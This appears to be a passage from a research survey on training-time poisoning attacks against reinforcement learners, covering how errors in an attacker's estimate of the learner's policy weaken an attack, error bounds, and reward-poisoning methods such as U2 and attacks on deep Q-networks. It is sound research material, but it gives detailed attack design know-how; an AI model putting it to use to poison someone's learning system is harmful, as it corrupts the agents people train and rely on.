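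Some learners deliberately restrict how far each update moves the policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced TRPO, which limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old policy and the new one. Pinsker's inequality converts such a limit into total variation distance. With a limit of 0.01, one update can change the policy by at most

$$\sqrt{0.01/2} \approx 0.07.$$

For a learner with two actions, this is as large as the noise bound for an estimate based on 50 visits. By the triangle inequality, an estimate that was exact five updates ago is now off by at most 0.35.

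The true error may be much smaller because changes in different directions partly cancel and Pinsker's inequality is loose for confident policies. If the learner stays with probability 0.95, a KL limit of 0.01 allows that probability to change by less than 0.04 in one update.

The calculation also requires the limit to hold in every state. The theory behind TRPO uses such a limit, but the practical algorithm limits only the average KL divergence over the states the learner visits. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that the average total variation distance is then at most 0.07 too, but the policy in a single state can change much more. Suppose the learner spends 1% of its time in state A and the policy changes only there. The KL divergence in A can then be as large as 1, which allows the probability of staying to rise from 0.5 to about 0.965 in one update. If the attacker misses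 that update, its estimate for A is off by more than 0.46, although its average error is below 0.005.

Even the average error has no simple cap over several updates, because each update's limit averages over the states the learner visited at the time. If the learner later spends more time in A, earlier changes in A count for more than they did when TRPO checked them. Averaging is still common practice. For example, *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) also replaces the worst-case state with an average over the batch.

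PPO, the algorithm used in several of the poisoning experiments, offers less protection against staleness than TRPO. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that PPO changes the learner's objective instead of imposing TRPO's constraint. In the common version, the objective depends on the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and moving the ratio further outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 doesn't improve the objective. If the ratio stayed in this range for every action, the total variation distance would be at most 0.1 per update. But this clipping doesn't pull the ratio back once it leaves the range, and training on other records can move it further out because they share the same network. An attacker therefore can't calculate a guaranteed error bound from the clipping range and the number of missed updates.

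### Has anyone tested the effect of delay?

No published poisoning experiment appears to isolate the effect of the estimate's age. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker that reads the Q-table at every step and one that never reads it, but not one that reads it every ten or every hundred steps. Sun and colleagues designed an attacker that updates its estimate in every round, including rounds it doesn't poison.

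Xu and colleagues didn't vary how often TEPA changes the environment or how many recorded actions it uses to infer the policy, so the slower start of the version that infers the policy doesn't show the effect of delay.

Research on teaching addresses this question more directly. Xu and colleagues note that teaching a learner is mathematically equivalent to attacking it, although the aims differ. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies a teacher that helps a learner infer which rewards explain the teacher's behaviour. The teacher chooses each demonstration according to the learner's current policy. One version of the teacher knows the learner's policy and update rule exactly. The other knows neither and estimates the policy by testing the learner at regular intervals, with a fixed number of tests from each starting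 state.

The interval between tests controls how stale the estimate is, and the number of tests controls how noisy it is, so this design could separate the two effects. In a simulated driving task, the teacher with the estimated policy did almost as well as the one with full knowledge. That result is encouraging for an attacker, but it doesn't show how much delay hurts performance, because the two teachers also differed in whether they knew the update rule.

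*Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) tracks the error of the teacher's estimate alongside the learner's progress, which the poisoning papers don't do. A teacher that carefully chose which states to ask about had a more accurate estimate at every step than one that didn't, and its learner did better. A third teacher, which used unmodified versions of the same algorithms, did well for the first six rounds and then fell behind, so a short experiment could give the wrong impression. These teachers differed in how they chose and used their questions, not in how old the answers were.

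Researchers could test the effect of staleness directly with the white-box version of VA2C-P. They could give the attack an exact copy of the learner's policy from 1, 2, 5 or 10 rounds earlier instead of the current policy, keeping the learner, environment, attack budget and random seeds the same. The copy contains no sampling noise, so any loss of effectiveness would come from staleness. In separate runs, they could test the effect of noise alone by giving the attack an estimate of the current policy based on a limited number of actions sampled outside training.

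The researchers would also need to record the distance between the estimate and the current policy, both on average and in the states that matter most to the attack, because a delay of five rounds could mean an error of 0.02 for one learner and 0.35 for another. A fixed delay also differs from a refresh interval. An attacker who copies the policy every six rounds is between zero and five updates behind, or 2.5 on average.

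A stale estimate may also harm an attack differently from a random error of the same size. If the attack is steadily lowering the probability of staying, an old estimate will always be too high, so the attacker will keep underestimating its progress. Another set of runs could test whether the difference matters by giving the attacker the current policy with random errors of the same size added.

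## How much does a given estimation error weaken an attack?

A noisy or out-of-date policy estimate weakens an attack only if it leads the attacker to choose a worse change to the data. A short derivation gives an upper bound on how much worse that choice can be. The derivation applies a standard argument from optimisation and is not a published theorem about poisoning.

### The cost of planning with a wrong estimate

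Let $F(D,\pi)$ be the attacker's loss if it makes the change $D$ to the data while the learner's current policy is $\pi$. The attacker's estimate of $\pi$ is $\hat\pi$, and $e$ is the total variation distance between the two policies in the state where they differ most. Suppose that, for any $D$, replacing $\pi$ with $\hat\pi$ alters the loss by at most $c\,e$, where the constant $c$ measures how sensitive the loss is to the policy.

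An attacker who knew $\pi$ would choose the best change, $D^*$. The real attacker chooses $\hat D$, the change that looks best under $\hat\pi$. Then

$$F(\hat D,\pi) \;\le\; F(\hat D,\hat\pi) + ce \;\le\; F(D^*,\hat\pi) + ce \;\le\; F(D^*,\pi) + 2ce.$$

The first and third inequalities use the assumption about $c$, once for each change. The second holds because $\hat D$ minimizes the loss under the estimate. So planning with the estimate instead of the true policy raises the loss by at most $2ce$.

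The factor of 2 appears because a wrong estimate can make a poor change look better and the best change look worse at the same time. Suppose the learner stays in state A with probability $p$, and the attacker's loss is $p$ if it makes change X and $1.19-p$ if it makes change Y, so $c$ is 1. If $p$ is 0.5, the losses are 0.5 for X and 0.69 for Y. An attacker that estimates $p$ as 0.6 calculates losses of 0.6 for X and 0.59 for Y, so it picks Y and loses 0.19 more than necessary, just under the bound of 0.2.

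An estimation error often weakens an attack by much less than the bound. In the earlier example with three actions, an attacker who mixed up *a* and *b* had an estimation error of 0.3. It expected to raise the probability of *c* from 0.10 to 0.12 but lowered it to 0.08. If its only alternative was to leave the data alone, it lost 0.02 by making the mistake, while the bound for these two policies is about 0.08.

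The derivation assumes that the attacker finds the best change under its estimate. If its search stops at a change whose predicted loss is $s$ higher than the lowest possible, the bound becomes $2ce+s$.

### A published version for a simpler learner

Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, use a similar argument for a *contextual bandit*, a learner that sees descriptions of several options, picks one and receives a reward. Its choice doesn't affect which options come next. The attacker alters the descriptions. It sees the true ones and the learner's choices, and fits a model of the learner's policy to a sliding window of recent records. It must also choose three weights that set how much each alteration favours effectiveness and two kinds of stealth.

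The proof splits the loss from choosing the wrong weights into three parts. Two come from errors in the model of the learner, one for the best weights and one for the chosen weights, and together they correspond to $2ce$. The third comes from learning by trial and error which weights work, and it corresponds to $s$.

Telikani and Gandomi also split the estimation error itself. In round $t$ it is at most

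$$\epsilon_{\text{mis}} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(K/\rho)}{W}}\right) + c_\beta\sqrt{\frac{I}{t}}.$$

The first term is the misfit that would remain with unlimited data, because the model can't represent the learner's policy exactly. The second is sampling error, which depends on the number of model parameters $d$, the number of options $K$, the window length $W$ and the allowed probability of failure $\rho$. The third is staleness, which grows with the number of rounds $I$ between refits and shrinks as the learner's policy stabilizes.

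They estimate the misfit at about 0.02, which adds at most 4 to the attacker's total loss over 200 attacks, and they call it the only part that grows in proportion to the number of attacks. That seems too optimistic, because with a fixed-length window the bound on the sampling error is the same in every round. Its total therefore also grows in proportion to the number of attacks, not to the square root of that number as in their theorem. The figure of 4 also omits the constant that corresponds to $2c$.

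### When small errors cost very little

The bound $2ce$ halves when the error halves, but the actual increase in the attacker's loss can shrink faster. Suppose the attacker can adjust the size of its change continuously, and its loss is bowl-shaped around the best change. The loss is nearly flat close to that point, so a slightly wrong change increases it very little.

To make this exact, suppose that the loss curves upwards in $D$ with a second derivative of at least $m$, and that an estimation error of $e$ shifts its slope by at most $b\,e$. At $\hat D$ the slope under the estimate is zero, so the true slope there is at most $be$. A function with this much curvature can't be far above its minimum where its slope is small, which gives

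$$F(\hat D,\pi) - F(D^*,\pi) \;\le\; \frac{b^2e^2}{2m}.$$

For example, suppose the attacker's loss is $(D-2p)^2$, where $D$ is the change it makes and $p$ is the quantity it estimates. If $p$ is 0.5, the best change is 1. An attacker that estimates $p$ as 0.6 makes a change of 1.2, and its loss is 0.04. If it estimates 0.55 instead, its loss is 0.01, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

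This result doesn't cover choices between separate options, such as X and Y above, or the decision whether to attack in a given round. It also fails when the best change is the largest one allowed. In that case a small error often doesn't weaken the attack at all, because the attacker still makes the largest change in the right direction, but an error that reverses the direction can weaken it a lot.

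### Why long horizons make the bound so weak

For an untargeted attacker, $c$ depends on how strongly the learner's total reward responds to the policy. The *performance difference lemma*, which He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, use in their analysis, gives the difference in value between two policies:

$$V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A^{\hat\pi}(s_t,a_t).$$

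The right-hand side sums the advantages of the actions the learner takes under its true policy, with each advantage calculated as if the learner would follow $\hat\pi$ afterwards.

Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1. Total discounted reward then lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the advantages in any one state span at most that range. They average zero under $\hat\pi$, so their average under $\pi$ is at most $e/(1-\gamma)$ away from zero. Adding up the discounted steps multiplies this by another $1/(1-\gamma)$:

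$$|V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s)| \;\le\; \frac{e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With an estimation error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 1 out of a possible 10. If the discount factor is 0.99, the bound equals the maximum possible value, 100, so it rules nothing out.

Two invented examples show how much the true error can vary. In both, the learner never makes a wrong move, but the attacker believes it does with probability 0.01. In the first environment, with states A and B, the learner loses one reward by moving. In the second, the learner earns 1 per step along a path, and one wrong move permanently ends its reward.

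| Discount factor | Highest possible total | Bound on the error | Error in A and B | Error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 50 |

The attacker's prediction is therefore least reliable where the learner can't recover from mistakes. The bound has to cover such environments, so it is far too high for A and B.

To plan an attack, the attacker also needs to predict the reward of the learner's next policy. If one update on the same data multiplies the distance between two policies by at most $L$, then $c$ is at most $L/(1-\gamma)^2$. Proposition 2 of Sun and colleagues contains a similar factor, but it bounds the damage from an attack, not how much an estimation error weakens one.

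A bound too loose to guarantee anything doesn't show that the attack fails, because it covers the worst environment and the worst arrangement of errors, and the attacker may face neither. The attacker also doesn't need accurate predictions to choose well, because only the differences between candidate changes matter. Suppose it predicts that the learner will earn 60 after one change and 50 after another, when the true figures are 40 and 30. Both predictions are 20 too high, but the attacker still picks the better change, so the errors don't weaken the attack.

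The horizon also matters less for a targeted attacker who measures success by the distance between the learner's policy and the target policy. By the triangle inequality, an estimation error of $e$ changes that distance by at most $e$, or by at most $Le$ after one update, and neither bound depends on the discount factor.

### Small errors in probability can become large errors in weights

Average estimation error can be a poor predictor of how much an attack is weakened when the attacker divides by a probability, as VA2C-P does. In the earlier example of a learner that rarely moves from A, an estimation error of only 0.08 gave a recorded move a fifth of its correct weight.

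Errors grow further when the attacker weights whole sequences of actions, because the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. If each of ten weights is 10% too high, the product is too high by a factor of $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. Over 100 steps, the factor is almost 14,000. Random errors in different states would partly cancel, but a sequence that keeps returning to the same state repeats the same error.

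VA2C-P weights each action separately, so errors don't multiply along the sequence. However, it uses the rewards that followed each action under the old policy, so it misses some of the effect of the learner's later behaviour. This inaccuracy would remain even if the policy estimate were perfect.

Errors in the two probabilities can also cancel. If the replica estimates that a probability falls from 0.11 to 0.055 when it really falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the estimated and true weights are both 0.5. The replica weakens the attack most when it is wrong about the proportion by which the policy will change.

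### Similar policies can respond differently to an attack

Many attacks use gradients, which give the direction of change that most improves the attacker's predicted outcome. Two policies can choose actions with the same probabilities and still have different gradients. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading in the recorded data. The learner's policy depends only on the first sensor, while the attacker's replica depends only on the second. The policies match in every recorded state, so the measured estimation error is zero, but altering the second reading to mislead the replica has no effect on the learner.

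When the effect of a change is roughly linear and the attack budget limits the change's overall size, the attack keeps a fraction of its effect equal to the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients. The attack loses about 1.5% of its effect at 10 degrees and half at 60 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees, it works against the attacker's goal.

The same problem affects attacks on rewards. An attacker who knows the simple softmax learner's action probabilities and step size can predict how its policy will respond to a given change in reward. But neural networks with different weights can give the same probabilities and then update differently on the same batch, so this knowledge isn't enough to predict a network's response.

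He and colleagues provide recent evidence on such mismatches, although they attacked trained policies that no longer updated. They altered the screens that a deep Q-network saw while playing Breakout, where it averaged 356 points without interference. They computed the alterations from the network itself in the white-box tests and from a substitute policy in the black-box tests.

| Attack | Score, white-box | Score, black-box | Share of the damage kept |
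|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 34 | 118 | 74% |
| PA-AD | 46 | 98 | 83% |
| S-T | 58 | 68 | 96% |
| AAT | 7 | 28 | 94% |

The last column compares the fall in score between the two tests. FGSM, which follows the gradient at each step, weakened the most. PA-AD uses reinforcement learning to find harmful alterations, and S-T tries to pick critical moments to attack. AAT, which He and colleagues developed, takes its earlier alterations into account.

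Using a substitute weakens some attacks more than others. FGSM did more damage than S-T when both had access to the network, but less when both used a substitute. An attacker with an inaccurate estimate might therefore do better with an attack that would be weaker under full knowledge.

He and colleagues suggest two reasons for the losses. The substitute's gradients may not match how the real policy makes decisions, and the alterations may *overfit* the substitute by exploiting quirks that the real policy lacks. Both are plausible, but the scores don't distinguish between them. The scores also don't show how much an attack weakens per unit of estimation error, because the comparison doesn't report the distance between the two policies.

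A substitute policy doesn't always help the attacker much. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also covers attacks on policies that have finished training. One of its attacks trained a substitute on 5,000 steps of recorded behaviour. Another had access to the agents' observations but not their actions, and it matched or beat the first in several tasks. In those tasks, lack of information about the policy can't have been the attacker's main difficulty.

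### Errors below a threshold may do no harm

Some attacks succeed completely or not at all, so an error has no effect until it is larger than the attack's safety margin. In the earlier attack on a Q-learner, the attacker wanted the entry for moving to exceed the entry for staying by 0.1. The attack failed because the attacker misjudged the entry for staying by 0.5, but it would have succeeded with an error of 0.05.

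Ma and colleagues build such a margin into their attack by requiring the target action to beat every other action by at least a chosen amount. In their example with states A and B, the smallest attack that makes moving better than staying by a margin of $m$ has size $1+m$. A margin of 0.1 requires an attack of size 1.1, and a margin of 1 requires an attack of size 2, which is the full swap of rewards.

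The margin needed can differ between states. In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the margin by which the target action must be better than an alternative is a constant divided by how often the learner would visit the state if it took the alternative there. With a constant of 0.01, the margin is 0.02 in a state that accounts for half the visits and 1 in a state that accounts for 1% of them. An attacker also has the fewest records of the learner's behaviour in rarely visited states.

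Extra budget can't make up for every error. Suppose the attacker wants a softmax learner with two actions to take the target action with probability 0.9, and stops when its estimate of that probability reaches 0.9. If the estimate might be too high by 0.09, the attacker has to continue until the estimate reaches 0.99. Starting from a probability of 0.5, this means moving the logits about twice as far as reaching 0.9 would. If the estimate might be too high by more than 0.1, the attacker can't guarantee success, because the estimate would have to exceed 1.

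Telikani and Gandomi also give a margin condition for the attack to succeed, but it appears to be reversed. Suppose the learner predicts rewards accurately, the best option is worth 0.3 more than the target option, and the attacker can shift the predicted reward of each by at most 0.1. The attack can't work, because the attacker can close a gap of only 0.2. Their formula subtracts 0.2 from 0.3, and they treat the positive result as room for error. A larger gap would then make the attack easier, when it should make it harder. Their lower bound on the damage to the learner uses this condition, so it isn't reliable evidence of how estimation error reduces that damage.

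### Has anyone varied the error directly?

No published training-time experiment on a reinforcement learner appears to vary only the error in the attacker's policy estimate. Comparisons between white-box and black-box attackers, such as the one by Sun and colleagues, cover at most two levels of error, and the size of the black-box attacker's error is unknown.

The closest work is again about teaching, but here the learner classifies examples. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that keeps a score for each possible rule and picks a rule with probability proportional to that rule's score. After each labelled example, the learner takes every rule that misclassifies the example and multiplies its score by $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The teacher looks for the smallest set of examples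 that will bring the learner's expected error below a threshold.

They first let the teacher be wrong about the learner's starting scores. If its estimates are between $1-\delta_1$ and $1+\delta_2$ times the true scores, the learner's final error is at most

$$\frac{1+\delta_2}{1-\delta_1}$$

times the threshold. For estimates within 10% of the truth, this is a factor of 1.22. The guarantee depends on relative errors, so it has the same weakness as the weights above. Estimating a score of 0.01 as 0.001 raises the factor to about ten.

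Mistakes about the learning rate can be much worse. Devidze and colleagues show that for any such mistake, however small, there are tasks in which the learner's final error is at least one half, which is no better than guessing.

The learner's update rule explains the difference. If the teacher overestimates a starting score by 10%, its estimate stays 10% too high after every example, but a wrong learning rate adds a new error each time. For example, if the true rate is 0.1 but the teacher thinks it is 0.2, the teacher will calculate that 14 examples are enough to reduce a wrong rule's score to 5% of its starting value. Those 14 examples will actually reduce it to only 23% of that value.

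In their tests, teaching seemed to fail mainly because the teacher misjudged when to stop. They suggest checking the learner's real progress during teaching. An attacker who can watch the learner act could do the same, but only as accurately as the learner's behaviour reveals its policy.

These results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because they are worst-case theorems about a teacher that chooses all its examples in advance, for a learner whose behaviour doesn't affect its later data. But they suggest an attacker might tolerate moderate errors about the current policy better than errors about the update rule. Researchers could test this with VA2C-P by giving one attacker the exact policy and a wrong step size, and another the correct step size and a policy estimate with a known error.

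## Which attacks work without any estimate of the policy?

An attacker can change the rewards so that the target policy becomes the best policy, then leave the learner to find it. The attacker doesn't need to know the learner's current policy or predict its next update, but has to assume that the learner improves reliably enough to reach the target from whatever policy it has now.

### Making the target policy the best one

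Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, study an attacker who knows the environment but not the learner's algorithm or internal parameters. Let $\rho(\pi,R)$ be the average reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns when the rewards are $R$. If the true rewards are $\bar R$ and the target policy is $\pi^\dagger$, the attacker solves

$$\min_R \|R-\bar R\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi^\dagger,R) \ge \rho(\pi,R)+\varepsilon \;\text{ for every other policy } \pi.$$

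The attacker looks for the smallest change in rewards that makes the target policy better than all others by a margin $\varepsilon$. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,023 other deterministic policies. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only the ten that differ from the target policy in a single state.

The cheapest solution may change the rewards for target actions, and the attacker would then keep paying after the learner had adopted the target policy. Against a learner that trains online, the attacker therefore leaves those rewards alone. The best solution then lowers the reward for any other action $a$ in state $s$ by

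$$\chi(s,a) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{\rho(\pi_{s,a},\bar R)-\rho(\pi^\dagger,\bar R)+\varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\right\}.$$

Here $\pi_{s,a}$ is the policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and otherwise follows the target policy, and $\mu(s)$ is the share of time $\pi_{s,a}$ spends in $s$.

States A and B again serve as an example, with a reward of 1 for choosing to stay and 0 for choosing to move. The theory requires every policy to visit every state, so in this example each action has the opposite effect 10% of the time. The target policy, "always move", earns 0. A learner that stays in A and moves in B spends 90% of its time in A and earns 0.9 per step. For the target policy to beat this learner by a margin of 0.1, the attacker must lower the reward for staying by (0.9 + 0.1)/0.9, or about 1.11, which reduces the learner's earnings to −0.1 per step.

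The attacker could reach the same margin by raising the reward for moving by 0.56 and lowering the reward for staying by 0.56. Each change is half as large, but the attacker has to make one on every step, for a total of about 5,600 over 10,000 steps. If it changes only the reward for staying, and the learner stays on 100 of those steps, the total is 111.

The learner's *regret* limits how often it departs from the target policy. Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with always following the best policy. The expected number of steps off the target policy is at most

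$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\left(\text{expected regret}+2\|V\|\right),$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest of the shares $\mu(s)$ above and $\|V\|$ measures how much the starting state affects the target policy's total reward. In the example, $\mu_{\max}$ is 0.9 and $\|V\|$ is 0. A learner with an expected regret of 100 over 10,000 steps therefore spends at most 900 of them off the target policy on average, and the attacker's changes add up to at most about 1,000. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, both averages per step fall towards zero.

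The attack doesn't use the learner's current policy. The attacker only needs to see which action the learner took, so an error in estimating the policy can't affect what the attacker does.

An attacker can also change the dynamics, by making non-target actions more likely to lead to the worst state. This fails if every action in every state gives the same reward, because no change to the dynamics can then make one policy better than another. In a simulated chain of four states, changing the rewards always worked, but changing the dynamics could not succeed once the required margin exceeded 0.85. Rakhsha and colleagues also attacked UCRL, a learner with a proven limit on its regret. The average change the attacker made per step fell towards zero only when it left target actions alone.

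### U2: an unknown learner in an unknown environment

The attack above requires a full model of the environment. In their later paper, Rakhsha and colleagues removed this requirement with an attack called U2. In U2's setting, $L$ learners train one after another in the same environment, for $T$ steps each. The learners could be virtual assistants that each learn a user's preferences separately. The attacker uses the first learners to explore the environment and then attacks the rest.

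The attacker assumes two things about every learner. With high probability, the learner takes clearly suboptimal actions on at most $N_T$ steps, where $N_T$ grows more slowly than $T$. And with probability at least $1-\beta$, it finds a policy within $\alpha$ of the best. The attacker doesn't need to know $N_T$, $\alpha$ or $\beta$.

In the exploration phase, the attacker replaces every reward with 0 or 1, chosen by a coin flip. All actions then look equally good, so a competent learner keeps trying them all in case one is slightly better, while the attacker records the true rewards and next states. Suppose a learner gets within 0.01 of the best policy except one time in a million, and any policy taking a certain action in a certain state spends at least 10% of its discounted time there. The theory then guarantees, with 90% probability, that the learner tries this action in this state at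 least 11 times. If the learner gets within 0.005 instead, this minimum rises to 45, so a better learner gives the attacker more data.

The attacker uses these records to work out a range of environments that could have produced them, then chooses reward changes that would work in all of them. An attacker who knew the environment would lower the reward for a non-target action by the action's value minus the target policy's value, plus a margin. The U2 attacker uses the highest plausible value for the action and the lowest plausible value for the target policy. In the original version of A and B, where actions never fail, staying once is worth 1 and always moving is worth 0. An attacker who knows each value only to within 0.2 lowers the reward for staying by 1.4 instead of 1, plus the margin in either case.

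Exploration ends once the attacker can guarantee that no reward change will exceed the ideal one by more than a chosen amount $m$. With probability at least $1-4p$, the average cost per step is then at most

$$\frac{k_0}{L}\left(\|R\|_\infty+\sigma\sqrt{2\log\frac{2k_0T}{p}}+1+\lambda\right) + \left(\Delta^*+\lambda+m\right)\frac{N_T}{T}.$$

The first term is the cost of exploration, which uses at most $k_0$ learners. $\|R\|_\infty$ is the largest average reward, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each step off the target policy. The second term is the cost of the attack phase, where $\Delta^*$ is the largest change an attacker who knew the environment would make. That attacker's bound is $(\Delta^*+\lambda)N_T/T$, so U2's bound is larger by $mN_T/T$ plus the cost of exploration. Since $k_0$ grows only with the logarithm of $L$, the exploration cost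 per learner is negligible with enough learners.

The stopping rule can require a very large number of records. With two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a noise level of about 1, $p = 0.05$ and 10,000 learners, it requires about 17 million records of every action in every state, even for a generous $m$ of 1. If each learner takes 1,000 steps, they produce only 10 million records in total, so the attacker would never finish exploring. A less cautious stopping rule might work well in practice, but the theorem wouldn't cover it. An attacker who has already watched many learners train undisturbed can skip exploration and use those records.

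### What an attacker can and can't force in episodes

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack that needs only one learner. The learner trains for $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, and its regret without an attack is of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms, which is the best possible rate.

In one of the two settings they study, the attacker may report rewards of any size. It doesn't know the average rewards but estimates them as training goes on, and it never estimates the dynamics. Instead, it makes every non-target action look so bad that the dynamics can't matter. At step $h$ of an episode, it reports a reward for such an action of

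$$\hat\mu_{\text{low}}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) - \varepsilon - (H-h)\left(\max\hat\mu_{\text{high}}-\min\hat\mu_{\text{low}}\right),$$

where $\hat\mu_{\text{low}}$ and $\hat\mu_{\text{high}}$ are cautious low and high estimates of average rewards. The last term covers the most that a learner could gain in the rest of the episode by reaching a better state.

Suppose an episode in A and B has ten steps, the target policy is "always move", the margin is 0.1, and the attacker has learned the average rewards accurately. If the learner stays on the first step, the attacker reports a reward of −9.1. An attacker who knew the dynamics would report −0.1, because staying once brings no later advantage. The first attacker therefore changes the reward by 10.1 instead of 1.1.

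Even with these exaggerated penalties, the total change in rewards is of order $\sqrt T$. If training lasts 100 times as long, the total grows about tenfold and the average per episode falls to about a tenth. Knowing the environment would reduce the attacker's total only by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log T}$. Rangi and colleagues calculate that U2's total change grows in proportion to $T$ because of its exploration phase, but they caution that the two settings aren't directly comparable.

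The result changes if reported rewards must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward for staying is 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, and the reward for moving is 1 from either state. Episodes last two steps, and the attacker wants the learner always to stay. A learner that stays twice in A gets 0.5 in total. One that moves to B and then stays gets at least 0.6, even if the attacker reports 0 for the move. Within these limits, the attacker can't make staying in A the better choice by changing only the rewards for non-target actions.

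This example assumes that the attacker never changes the reward for a target action. Without that rule, the attacker could raise the reward for staying in A from 0.25 to 0.31, but it would have to do so in every episode that starts there, so the total change in reward would grow in proportion to $T$. The impossibility therefore applies to attacks whose total change grows more slowly than $T$.

Changing only actions fails in the same example. The attacker can turn the first move into a stay, but a learner that chose to move then earns as much as one that chose to stay, so the target policy is never strictly better. For their action attacks, Liu and Lai require every state to have an action worse than the target action, which isn't true here. They prove that when this condition holds and the attacker knows the environment, the expected number of changed actions is at most the learner's regret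 divided by the smallest gap in value between the target action and the worst one.

An attacker who can change both actions and rewards succeeds without knowing anything about the rewards or dynamics. Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker replaces its action with the target action and reports a reward of 0. In the example, moving now has the same effect as staying but gives no reward. The number of altered actions and the total change in rewards are both of order $\sqrt T$ divided by the smallest average reward for a target action. The attack therefore requires more changes when the target action in some state has an average reward close to 0.

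No attack whose total changes grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$ can guarantee success against every such learner. An existing robust algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt T + C^2$ when the attacker's changes add up to $C$. If $C$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, this algorithm's average regret still goes to zero, so it still learns the policy that is best in the real environment.

### When is reward poisoning possible at all?

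Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give a test for *linear MDPs*. In these environments, a list of $d$ numbers $\phi(s,a)$, called features, describes each action in each state, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of the features. At step $h$, the true reward is $\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta_h$. The attacker looks for replacement weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ by solving

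$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\epsilon,\theta^\dagger}\;\epsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad & Q_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q_h(s,a)+\epsilon \;\text{ for every other action } a,\\
& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h^\dagger = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h, \qquad \|\theta_h^\dagger\|\le\sqrt d.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $Q_h$ is the total reward from step $h$ onwards under the replacement weights. The first two conditions apply only in states that the target policy visits. They make the target action better than every other action by $\epsilon$ and leave that action's reward unchanged. The last condition limits the size of the new rewards.

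The environment is *attackable* if, for every learner whose average regret goes to zero, some attack makes both the share of episodes in which the learner doesn't follow the target policy and the attack's average cost go to zero. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the environment is attackable if and only if the best $\epsilon$ is greater than zero.

Features can protect a learner. Suppose a vehicle can drive at a slow, medium or fast speed, and the learner models the reward as a linear function of speed. The attacker wants the learner to choose medium but can't change the reward for medium. Any straight line through that point makes slow or fast at least as good, so the best $\epsilon$ is 0 and the attack fails.

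A learner with a separate table entry for each speed would have no such protection, because the attacker could lower the rewards for slow and fast independently. The proof that an environment resists attack requires only one learner that the attacker can't steer with little tampering, and it uses LSVI-UCB, which fits a linear model. So the proof doesn't show that every learner in the environment is safe.

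The test also covers the two-step example of Rangi and colleagues, for which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report a best margin of −0.1 (0.5 − 0.6). That figure assumes episodes can start in either state. If every episode starts in A, a learner that always stays never sees B. The attacker can then plan to report a reward of 0 for staying in B on the second step, and never has to make that change once the learner has adopted the target policy. This raises the best margin to 0.25 and makes the attack possible. The earlier impossibility result excludes this change because staying is also the target action in B.

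The guarantee is weaker for an attacker who doesn't know the environment. The total attack cost is of order $T^{3/4}$, and the proof requires several conditions on the data and a learner that acts on an optimistic model of the environment. If the method's checks fail, a different attack may still work in that environment.

To try the test on more realistic tasks, the researchers learned linear approximations of three control problems. They collected 100 versions that the test classified as attackable and 100 as robust, and trained for up to 20,000 episodes.

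| Task | Attackable: target behaviour reached | Robust: target behaviour not reached |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The predictions were usually right, but the attacker succeeded in about one in ten of the versions classed as robust. The approximations varied so much between training runs that the same task could fall into either class, so a result for one approximation is weak evidence about the original task.

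### Attacks on deep learners

The attacker in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* knows which states and actions are possible and sees each state, action and reward. It doesn't know the learner's algorithm or network, the reward function or the dynamics, and it keeps no record of the past. Its rule is to subtract

$$\Delta \cdot d(a,\pi^\dagger(s))$$

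from each reward. With a fixed set of actions, the distance $d$ is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. With continuous actions, $d$ grows in proportion to the distance from the target action, up to 1. The researchers call this the "adaptive target attack", but it isn't adaptive in the sense that Zhang and colleagues use, since the penalty depends only on the state and action.

The analysis assumes that the learner will act almost optimally on most steps in the poisoned environment. If the learner's average distance from the best actions there is at most $\delta$, except with probability $p$, then its average distance from the target actions is at most $\delta+p$, and the average change in reward is at most $(\delta+p)\Delta$. Because the assumption already includes much of what the attack has to achieve, the evidence for the attack comes mainly from experiments. Each experiment was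 run ten times, on several variants of the deep Q-network and on the continuous-control algorithms TD3, DDPG and SAC. The target policies were of random, medium or expert quality.

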